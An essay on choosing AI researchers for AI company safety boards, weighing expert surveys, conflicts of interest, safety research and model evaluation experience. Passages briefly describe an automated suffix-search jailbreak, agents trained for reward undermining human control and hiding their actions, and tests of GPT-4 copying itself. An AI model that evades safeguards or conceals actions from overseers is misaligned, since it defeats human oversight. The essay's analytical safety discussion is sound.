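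Researchers can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. That is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and some of those who agreed must have been among the 63% who did not know the concept. Testing candidates' vocabulary would therefore partly measure which blogs they read.

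### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers' views, asking authors at leading conferences about the future of their field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that 2,778 of about 20,000 researchers took part in the group's third survey, in 2023. Half of those who answered a question about human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave it a probability of 5% or more.

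Survey respondents got different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% among those asked about future AI advances causing such an outcome, and 10% among those asked about human inability to control future AI systems causing it. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to extinction, so the narrower question should have had the lower median. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

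Forecasts of progress changed even more with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, points out that the same survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The two milestones differ, but it is hard to see why automating every job would take another 69 years once machines could do every task better than people. Even when the definition stayed the same, framing the question differently moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

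According to Sarma and colleagues, this was still the most recent large survey of its kind in early 2026. The LEAP panel is surveyed more often and with more precise questions, but it is far smaller.

Some researchers thought the AI Impacts questions were biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be better than people at everything, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think extinction is a real concern.

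The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but its figure is a weak estimate of the risk because it doubles when the question is reworded. The tournament's figures may have a similar weakness, even though its participants spent months on them. The background material for its question about AI and extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have drawn some participants' answers toward 5%.

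A selector who asks a candidate for a P(doom) in an interview will have the same problem. The selector would learn more by asking for the probability of a specific event by a specific date, then asking again later in different words and checking whether the answers are consistent.

### Foreseeing progress, knowing the arguments and estimating risk

People who want researchers on boards sometimes claim that researchers foresee what AI will be able to do, know the arguments about its dangers, and estimate those dangers well. Any one of these could be true of a candidate without the others.

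Some evidence supports the claim about foresight. AI experts were less surprised than superforecasters by progress between 2022 and 2025, and LEAP's experts expect more progress than the public does on most questions. This would be useful on a safety committee, because a director who expects models to improve quickly will ask for harder tests before the current ones stop being informative. But the experts' advantage over good generalists was small in 2022 and had vanished or reversed on some questions by 2026. The experts also repeatedly underestimated progress, so a board that relied on the typical expert's forecast would have prepared too late, regardless of the expert's citation count.

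The claim that machine learning researchers know the arguments about AI risk is weak as a generalization, since most of Field's respondents knew little about two of the main ideas in safety research. A particular candidate might know the arguments, and a selector can find out in a conversation. A candidate who doesn't know them could learn the main ones in much less time than it takes to learn how to train a model.

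An unconcerned researcher can be right without knowing the arguments. Someone who has spent years watching models fail in mundane ways may have good grounds for doubting that they will soon resist being switched off, whether or not that person knows the term for it. A person can also know the whole literature and overestimate the danger, especially if they chose the field because they were already frightened. But a board with an uninformed director loses the ability to tell whether a reassuring report has dealt with the relevant danger, which even a director whose overall view turned out to be correct could miss.

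Almost no evidence supports or contradicts the claim that researchers estimate risk well. Nobody can yet score a forecast about extinction, accuracy on short-run questions did not favor either side in the tournament, and the few scored forecasts about nearer dangers came mostly from junior people. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some about nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. The results may show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about catastrophe.

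The most distinguished researchers disagree about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, while LeCun, as Field notes, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. According to Sarma and colleagues, even coworkers who share a background and have the same evidence often disagree widely about risk. Since researchers with three of the best records in the field reach such different estimates, a selector can't infer a candidate's judgment about risk from their research record.

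## Checking whether a capabilities career brings a stake in scaling

A director can follow the technology, know the arguments about its dangers and still lean toward approving releases. Some people suspect this of capabilities researchers, who work to make AI systems more capable. They worry that these researchers have a stake in scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computing power and data. Their objection is that, given the same evidence, people who built their careers on making models more capable would favor training larger ones sooner than equally knowledgeable people without such careers.

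The objection depends on the words "equally knowledgeable", since a board should want to hear capabilities researchers' reasons if they favor scaling only because they understand it better. It also doesn't imply that anyone is dishonest, because people can be biased without noticing.

There is very little direct evidence. Nobody seems to have shown the same safety report to researchers with different careers and compared their votes. The nearest evidence comes from grant reviewers and drug advisers, a few surveys, and statements by prominent researchers.

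### How a career could create the lean

The engineer who spent four years helping to train language models at a frontier AI developer may also favor scaling. That career and that leaning could be linked in four ways, which need different remedies.

The engineer may have chosen the work out of optimism about AI. People who expected large models to be useless or disastrous mostly didn't apply, so the field could lean toward scaling even if the work never changed anyone's mind. A selector might find signs of this optimism in old talks or blog posts, but papers rarely reveal why their authors entered a field. Selling shares or waiting two years wouldn't make the engineer less optimistic. A board can appoint other directors who came to the subject for different reasons, and it can ask the engineer what test result would justify holding a model back.

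Someone who has spent years on a training method has a motive to believe that it is safe. Publications are very useful for identifying this motive, because they show what the candidate invented and defended. The natural remedy is recusal, which means sitting out a decision. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) describes a former US legal rule of this kind for some committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency could let an adviser with a financial interest vote if the committee needed that person's expertise, but not if the adviser's own scientific work was at issue. Recusal would suit a director who had invented one particular safeguard, but someone whose life's work is scaling would have a conflict over nearly every release. A board might do better to consult that person as an adviser.

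**Professional ties.** The engineer's former colleagues may have built the model under review, and the engineer may hope to work with them again. Author lists, acknowledgments and past employers reveal many of these ties, but not friendships or hopes for a job. If the engineer discloses a tie, the other directors can allow for it. A waiting period between leaving the company and joining its board gives ties time to weaken. A second waiting period, after the director leaves the board, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Without one, a director could move from the board to a job at the company, as Cuéllar moved from Anthropic's Trust to an executive post at Anthropic.

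Money is the easiest stake to check, because a selector can ask for a signed list of financial interests. The FDA's disclosure form covers stocks, employment, consulting, grants, patents, work as an expert witness, and paid teaching, speaking and writing. Selling shares removes the financial interest in them completely. If a director can't yet sell shares in the developer, recusal is the next best remedy, but the director would have to sit out nearly every important vote.

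The form should also ask about ties to rival companies. Ackerley and colleagues counted 45 conflicts involving competitors of the company whose product was under review, and only 12 involving the company itself. Shares in a rival AI developer could even give a director a reason to delay a release.

Selectors also have to decide whose financial interests count. A later FDA policy generally allowed advisers to take part only if their conflicting interests were worth less than $50,000. According to Psychiatric News, that total included the holdings of spouses and minor children but not grants to the adviser's employer. Under that rule, a professor whose university laboratory received $1 million of computing time from an AI developer could declare nothing.

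### Grant reviewers judging their own area

The best study of experts judging their own field is *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017). It found that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States, were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

When a cancer researcher favors cancer projects, it is hard to tell whether the preference reflects bias or information about which projects are good. One way to tell is to compare how the reviewer treats strong and weak applications. Better information should help the strong applications and hurt the weak ones, while bias should help both.

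*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft of the study, describes the method in detail and covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The committees had permanent members, who served four-year terms, and temporary members, who had similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

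Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants often proposed work they had nearly finished, so many published it even without the grant. Li matched the applications to these papers and used the papers' citations to measure quality.

In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But reviewers were also better at recognizing good work in their own area. If committees had treated related applicants as unrelated, removing both the bias and the benefit of reviewers' knowledge, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The published version concludes, more cautiously, that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

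The draft also contains a model of when a biased expert is still worth listening to. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that projects range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that the committee can always spend the money on something worth 60. An honest expert who can see each project's quality recommends those above 60. An expert who personally gains B points from each approval recommends everything above 60 − B. The average quality of the recommended projects is then

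(100 + 60 − B) / 2 = 80 − B/2

The committee should follow the advice as long as this average is above 60, which means as long as B is below 40. Honest advice is worth 8 points per project to the committee, compared with rejecting everything. The bias reduces this value by B²/200, which is half a point if B is 10, 2 points if B is 20, and all 8 if B is 40. The advice therefore loses little of its value when the stake is small, but it can become worthless when the stake is large. The other members also need to know roughly how large the stake is, which is a good argument for disclosure.

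This suggests that an AI board could accept members with a mild attachment to the field but should refuse those with a large shareholding. But the NIH study measured quality by citations, which come from other researchers. It can therefore detect a reviewer's preference for one specialty over another, but it would probably miss a bias that the whole profession shares, and the objection to capabilities researchers concerns a bias of that kind. A bad release could also injure people who had no part in the decision, whereas a poor grant mostly wastes money.

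There is no easy way to keep experts' knowledge and remove their bias, as Li told the American Economic Association for *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The FDA's limited waiver partly addresses this by letting an adviser with a conflict of interest join the discussion but not vote.

### Drug advisers with ties to industry

Ackerley and colleagues studied 124 standing members of FDA advisory committees at 16 meetings. Of these, 32 had waivers that allowed them to take part despite a financial conflict. The researchers scored each member's expertise from 0 to 1, using years of experience, years of clinical work, number of publications and h-index. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31. The average member without a waiver would need about 260 more publications to close that gap through publications alone.

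The members with waivers may look more expert because of how the FDA granted waivers, even if ties to industry are equally common at every level of expertise. The FDA gave 85% of the waivers on the ground that its need for the person's services outweighed the conflict of interest, so it may have kept less expert people with conflicts out of the meetings. The difference in expertise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the best experts are the ones with ties to industry. If they are, it would be harder to find a director who is both expert and independent. Among those with waivers, the more expert members did not have larger financial interests.

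The researchers also looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, most with strong records, and 30 of these had stated in published papers that they had no conflicts. But when FDA staff ran the same search on the 17 members, they found direct financial conflicts for only 11, and three of the others had stated in print that they had none. Some of the interests they missed may have arisen later or been too small for a journal to require disclosure, but a selector still shouldn't rely on the disclosures at the end of a candidate's papers.

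Ackerley and colleagues, working under contract to the FDA, doubted that the agency could assemble committees without conflicts of interest. Several public interest groups reanalyzed the study and told the agency that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). FDA staff and former advisers told the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that industry wanted the same experts. The GAO thought that the agency, which had relied heavily on word of mouth, might have recruited more easily if it had searched more widely. Far fewer people understand frontier models than understand cancer drugs, so AI developers have a harder search. Still, 88 hours is about two weeks' work for one person, which is a small effort to fill a board seat.

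None of this shows whether the conflicts changed any votes. The consumer group Public Citizen looked for such an effect in 221 FDA meetings between 2001 and 2004. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the group found only a weak relationship between some types of conflict and how members voted, and excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes. The group still recommended that people with large interests recuse themselves.

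Financial interests in AI can be much larger than those at the FDA, where the median waiver covered interests worth $14,500. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was planning a share listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, one millionth of the company would be worth $2 million. The weak relationship at the FDA therefore offers little reassurance about a director with shares in an AI developer.

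### What surveys of researchers show

If working for a company made researchers less worried, surveys might show a difference between industry and universities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure was similar in academia and industry. Field's smaller survey found industry respondents only slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated.

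This is weak evidence against the objection. Of the 3,718 answers the London team analyzed, only about 126 mentioned existential risk, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. "Industry" also includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model. And respondents were naming their greatest worry, so someone who answered "misinformation" might still think extinction quite likely.

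The survey didn't ask about scaling, but about 1.6% of respondents said they worried most about how fast increasingly large models were arriving, and 1.0% that progress might stall. Karanam doesn't break these answers down by employer, though that breakdown would have been more useful here than the figure for extinction.

Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of the frontier developers, including senior researchers, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many of the signers presumably held shares. But they chose to sign, so they may not be representative of their colleagues, and it is easier to call for such tools than to vote to use them on one's own employer's next model.

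### Hinton, Bengio and Coxon

The objection does not fit some of the best-known people in the field. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the two joined the call in October 2026.

Jacob Coxon's case is more striking because he had money at stake. He spent three years working on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had been there four months and would have received his first shares two months later. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors,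 but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

A selector who read only Coxon's file would probably have marked him down for his career in capabilities research, his recent colleagues at two developers, and the OpenAI shares he still holds. A file can show reasons a person might be biased, but how the person acted when those reasons applied is better evidence. Giving up shares is good evidence of independence from Anthropic, though not of accurate judgment about risk.

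Bengio's case supports the objection more than it first appears to. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Bengio wrote that for a long time he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning" and dated his change of mind to the release of ChatGPT. This is one person's memory of his own motives, but it describes an eminent researcher whose attachment to his work affected his judgment for years. It suggests that a short waiting period would do little to reduce such attachment.

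Bengio acknowledges in the appeal that there are real reasons to stay, including better access to information and resources. He also has a stake of his own now, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and he invites the people who leave to work there or at similar organizations.

People know about these cases because they are surprising, so they can't show what capabilities researchers are like on average. A researcher who keeps training larger models and sees no problem doesn't make the news. If 90% of 10,000 capabilities researchers leaned toward scaling, the other 1,000 would still be more than twice the number needed for a letter with 400 signatures. LeCun's lack of concern can't show what the average researcher is like either.

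Departures may also change the mix of views among those who stay. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried, and each year 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others leave. With no new hires, the company would have about 10 worried researchers and 51 others after three years. The worried share would have fallen from 30% to 17% without anyone changing their mind. About half of those who left would be worried, so a selector would get a very different impression of the profession from former employees than from long-serving ones. If many people follow Bengio's advice, the difference will grow.

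The people who stay may not be more hopeful, however. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that more senior employees at AI developers are more concerned. He was speaking for himself and giving only his impression. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, has stayed, though he agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon described those who remain as more resigned than hopeful, doing their own work as safely as they can because they think the race will happen anyway.

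A person can think the danger is very high and still support training the next model, for fear that a less careful company will build a similar one first. Asking candidates for their probability of catastrophe would not reveal this, so it would be better to ask what they would do if the tests were inconclusive and a rival was about to launch.

### When enthusiasm is justified

Capabilities researchers can fairly reply that they are enthusiastic because they are right. People who bet their careers on scaling expected large models to become very useful, and the models did. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the progress that followed. Researchers may also have good reasons for hope about safety. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models tend to follow their users' intentions better, although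 their failures can do more damage. Someone who has trained several generations of models may have seen that improvement firsthand.

Someone who correctly predicted that models would improve may still be wrong that they are safe to release. But hope alone doesn't prove bias. The bank directors whose expertise was associated with greater risk-taking may also have judged correctly, at least for their shareholders.

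A selector could adapt Li's way of separating information from bias to test an individual candidate, using two invented safety reports that reach the same reassuring conclusion, one based on thorough tests and the other on weak ones. A hopeful but well-informed candidate should accept the thorough report and send the weak one back. A candidate who approves both either lacks technical fluency or wants the release too much, and questions about the weak report should show which. A candidate who rejects both may be too reluctant to approve a release.

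The test is limited because candidates have nothing at stake in it. A candidate with $2 million in shares could pass easily and still find reasons to approve a real model just before its launch, so selectors would still need to make the candidate sell the shares.

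## Safety research and evaluation experience as alternative evidence

A selector who worries about capabilities researchers' attachment to scaling could look for a candidate from AI safety. OpenAI cited safety work when it appointed both of the AI researchers now on its Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Someone with a background in AI safety may have done safety research, or may have evaluation experience, meaning they have tested AI systems for dangerous abilities or behavior and reported the results. Many people have done both, but a selector should assess them separately because they are evidence of different things.

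Nobody seems to have compared how directors with the two backgrounds vote. The evidence comes from surveys and experiments with safety researchers, and from public information about two appointments.

### What safety research shows

Safety researchers study how AI systems fail. They might train a model to behave well and then discover that it misbehaves when nothing in its instructions suggests it is being tested, or search for prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Someone who has done this for years can compare a reassuring report with the many failures they have seen, and is much more likely than most of the researchers in Field's survey to know the main arguments about risk. Much of this work involves training and testing models, so a good record in it usually shows technical fluency too.

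However, people use "AI safety" for work as varied as mathematical theories of idealized agents, filters for offensive language, the reliability of self-driving cars and essays on regulation. A candidate could have ten papers in the field and never have worked with a language model. It would help to ask the candidate which failure each piece of work was meant to prevent and how they know whether it did.

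Some supposed progress in safety is progress in capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined dozens of models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Several did so closely, including a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could do better on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, and anyone who reported the gain would seem to have made the model safer. On WMDP, the set of questions about weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they had more hazardous knowledge.

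Those results concern the models of 2024, and researchers have since tried to build tests that separate the two qualities. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked a model a question neutrally to find its normal answer. They then pressured it to answer differently, for instance by having it write for a company with something to hide, and compared the two answers. Larger models were more often correct when asked neutrally, but not more honest under pressure. A candidate who understands safety research well should be able to explain which of their own results would have appeared anyway in a larger model.

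### A safety method that made better products

A single method can also serve both safety and capability. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to develop. He and his co-authors, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI systems toward goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down as a formula. In one experiment, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip.

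To use the method on a language model, a company starts with a model that has learned to predict text. It asks people to compare pairs of the model's answers. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Finally, the company trains the language model by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly. It usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the language model may otherwise produce strange answers that score well but aren't good.

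RLHF is safety research in that it can teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also makes a model much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with much the same method, later that year.

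Whether this counts against the people who developed RLHF is debatable. They can argue that it mostly made existing abilities easier to use, and that companies would otherwise have made chatbots helpful some other way, perhaps one that gave people less control. A critic could reply that useful chatbots brought in money for further scaling. Training models for reward also raises a technical worry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that developers now train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can", which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents suggest that this danger is more than theoretical.

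Work on RLHF is excellent evidence of technical fluency, but it doesn't show that a person is impartial about scaling. A safety researcher may have invented something that a company's products depend on, and may be as reluctant as any other inventor to find fault with it.

### How far safety researchers agree

If safety research gives people reliable judgment, experienced safety researchers should often agree about which work is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this agreement in *TASTE* while building a test for AI models. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and had an AI model write three research proposals for each of 45 questions. For each question, four researchers separately scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

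Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. The researchers agreed with these people on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions, barely more than chance, and 49% of the time afterward. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. It was 68% in those cases, but they made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

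To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that researchers would agree on these 77% of the time. That figure applies only to the clearest cases, and agreement was much lower for typical proposals.

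Agreement is not accuracy, but it gives a rough idea of how accurate the researchers could be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher has the same probability *p* of picking it and makes mistakes independently. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% would mean each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. If the researchers share biases, they will sometimes agree on the wrong proposal, and their accuracy could be lower.

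More senior researchers might have agreed more. The participants had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and some disagreements arose because a participant had misread the text. Others were about substance, such as how well a technique would work. Choosing a research project is also a different task from deciding on a release. Even so, a board with one safety researcher shouldn't assume that others in the field share that person's view.

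AI models can't yet be relied on to judge which safety research is worth doing. The best one Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most of the others did about as well as chance. AI already beats human experts at designing efficient experiments, but that seems to be a different skill from judging what to research.

Safety experts disagree more about some subjects than others. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated the importance of different areas of research on AI reliability and security. They largely agreed about the importance of evaluation methods and of detecting abilities that nobody has measured yet (standard deviations of about 0.7 and 0.6 points). They agreed less about "feature and circuit analysis", which tries to work out what the parts inside a neural network do (1.7 points). Only seven people rated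 that area, and no more than 16 rated either of the others, so the contrast is suggestive at best. If experts do agree most about testing, that would help boards, because test results are what a safety committee mainly has to assess.

### The appointments of Kolter and Christiano

OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Kolter was joining its board, citing his expertise in AI safety and alignment. Much of his research is on robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving properly when someone tries to make it fail. In the announcement, OpenAI credited him with the first methods for creating deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. The guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change to the input, within stated limits, can change the model's answer.

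In 2023 his team showed that a computer could search automatically for ways around language models' safeguards. The search adds a string of characters to a forbidden request, then repeatedly makes small changes to the string that make the model more likely to comply. This experience is directly useful for reading safety reports, because someone who has done such work would see at once that a model's refusal of 98 out of 100 forbidden requests made in the ordinary way is weak evidence of how it will respond to a determined attacker.

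Board chair Bret Taylor praised Kolter's "deep technical understanding". The announcement doesn't cover how well he estimates risks or whether he has ever advised against a launch. It does list his industry jobs, including chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. AI developers are natural customers for such a company, so a selector would want to know about any contracts between Gray Swan and OpenAI.

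The OpenAI Foundation gave different reasons for Christiano's appointment in September 2026, crediting him with evaluation experience and independence as well as technical skill. It emphasized his government work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, where he evaluated frontier models, including for capabilities relevant to national security. It also mentioned that he had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

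He sits on the Foundation's board and its safety committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a senior adviser at CAISI, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI. This deals with an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses an experienced evaluator for that work.

Christiano did something that few candidates do, which was to publish numbers. In his statement on joining, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, having warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He described the figures as subjective beliefs and not the output of a precise model. Together they imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two years is

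1 − 0.85/0.96 ≈ 0.115

which is about 6% a year.

In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that the board member had changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The change may be smaller than the headline suggests, because his September figure of 4% was already proportionally closer to 10%, which is two and a half times as large, than to 1%, which is a quarter as large.

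A selector can't learn much from these estimates about how good his judgment is, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the true risk is 4% or far lower. Constantin also reported a forecast that will be easier to check: if AI developers keep up their present pace, Christiano thinks the odds of superintelligence arriving in the next year are roughly one in three.

The November interview is better evidence of his independence. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his argument that AI developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, Christiano fears, a foreign rival could steal them, and the American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He thought that better security would take at least months, and conceded that his view was not widely held. He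 was speaking as a private citizen, and what he said in an interview may not show how he would vote. But two months after joining, he was publicly recommending something that would require a large sacrifice from OpenAI.

### Christiano's past ties to OpenAI

Some critics think his history with OpenAI makes him a poor choice. One concern is what he signed when he left in 2021. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who broke the promise could lose their equity, according to Fortune (2024). Some also had to keep the agreement secret.

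*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from when Christiano was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, named him among several influential people who might have signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. It argued that the public could hardly trust people to evaluate or regulate AI if they were legally bound not to criticize a leading developer. Since signatories might not be allowed to admit they had signed, the post asked anyone free of such an agreement to say so, which would make other people's silence informative. One reply is that most people would not consider testing a model for the government to be disparagement.

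After OpenAI appointed Christiano, people asked him about this in an online discussion. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, but disagreed with his critics' legal and practical analysis of it. He wrote that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and holds none now. One person who had at first counted his silence against him found his explanation fairly reasonable. OpenAI had also promised in 2024 to release former employees from these agreements, though the release may not have reached everyone.

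The agreement is less likely to have influenced his government work because he had no equity, and losing equity was the main penalty for breaking it. He also had less to lose by disclosing the agreement earlier, although the contract may still have bound him. Selectors could avoid the problem by asking every candidate to list their agreements with AI developers and requiring the developers to waive any that restrict criticism.

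Another safety researcher with past ties to OpenAI objected more broadly, arguing that such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the objector, to act with less integrity. On this view, joining the board in effect means agreeing not to speak frankly about AI companies. Christiano's public call for a pause counts against the strongest version of this claim. But a researcher who is outspoken about the industry might still be lenient with colleagues at a meeting, and the committee's confidentiality makes that hard for outsiders to detect.

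The objection may apply to many safety researchers. Much of the field's best-paid work is at AI companies, and researchers elsewhere often need those companies' models, grants or goodwill. Choosing overseers with experience in safety rather than capabilities research therefore does little by itself to ensure their independence.

### Testing models and reporting the results

Evaluation experience is closer to the committee's own work. An evaluator has to decide what incomplete results mean, sign a conclusion and send it to people who may have hoped for a different one. METR and Apollo Research are two of several outside organizations that do this for frontier models. Apollo concentrates on whether models deceive people or pursue aims their users didn't give them.

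Evaluators usually start by negotiating which versions of the model they will get, for how long, and what they may publish. They then build tasks, try hard to draw out the ability they are testing, and read the records of what the model did. Reading the records is slow but often changes the result. Suppose a model fails 20 hacking tasks, and the records show that 12 of the failures happened because a password had expired. Only 8 of the failures are real, and the evaluators have to rerun the other 12 tasks before they can say much about the model. A director who has done this work will know to ask how many of the records somebody read.

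The last step of an evaluation is to turn the results into a conclusion that someone can act on, such as "this model could not help a novice build a weapon" or "we can't rule it out". Many good researchers never have to do this, because they can end a paper by calling for more research.

A selector could start with evaluation reports that the candidate signed. These often have many authors, so the selector could ask who wrote the conclusion and whether anybody disagreed with it. The selector should then look for checkable predictions. If a candidate wrote that outsiders would probably not get past a model's safeguards in the first month, there should be evidence by now of whether they did.

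It is especially useful to know whether the candidate ever advised against a release or refused to endorse a company's conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators who are willing to report bad news raise a serious objection in 20% of their evaluations, and those who avoid conflict do so in 2%. A selector who thinks a candidate is equally likely to be either kind learns that the candidate raised no serious objections in 12 evaluations. The chance of such a record is about 7% for a willing evaluator (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07) and about 78% for one who avoids conflict (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). The probability that the candidate is willing to report bad news therefore falls from 50% to about 8%.

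The models in those 12 evaluations may have been harmless, so a selector should find out what they were before drawing this conclusion. The candidate may also have raised objections that are confidential, but a former colleague could at least confirm that there were some. A selector learns no more from a candidate who objected in every evaluation than from one who never did.

Admitted errors are a good sign too. Anyone who has evaluated models for several years will have missed an ability, trusted a faulty scoring program or drawn too much from a small sample. A candidate who published a correction has shown they will change a stated position even when it hurts their reputation, which directors may have to do when new evidence arrives just before a launch. A candidate who can't remember any errors has either done few evaluations or not gone back to check them.

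### What evaluators can miss

Evaluators can report only on what a company lets them test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early example, in which a team at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. They found the versions they tried ineffective at this. But they could not train the model further for the task, as an attacker with a stolen copy might, and they did not have the final version that OpenAI released. Their result, though useful, was therefore weaker evidence about the released model than about the versions they tested.

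The team later became METR, which still tests OpenAI's models. Christiano may therefore have to assess reports from an organization that grew out of his own. This is a milder conflict of interest than owning shares, but the rest of the committee should know about it.

A small organization that needs early access to each new model may hesitate to publish a harsh report about a company that can exclude it next time. The company does have reasons not to retaliate, since cutting off a critic would look bad and might worry regulators. Access terms vary between companies and between evaluators, so a selector should ask what the candidate's terms were, whether the company could delay or edit the report, and what it asked the candidate to remove. An evaluator who turned down an assignment because the access was too poor to support a conclusion has also shown judgment, though their published reports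 wouldn't show it.

Tests also cover only dangers somebody has thought of. People who test whether models can help make biological weapons learn a lot about that danger and may learn little about others. Some dangers don't show up in a model's behavior. Christiano said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Even a perfect test of a model's hacking skill would not have revealed those breaches. His main fear is that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. That fear is partly about what companies do with models before releasing them, so a test just before launch would come too late.

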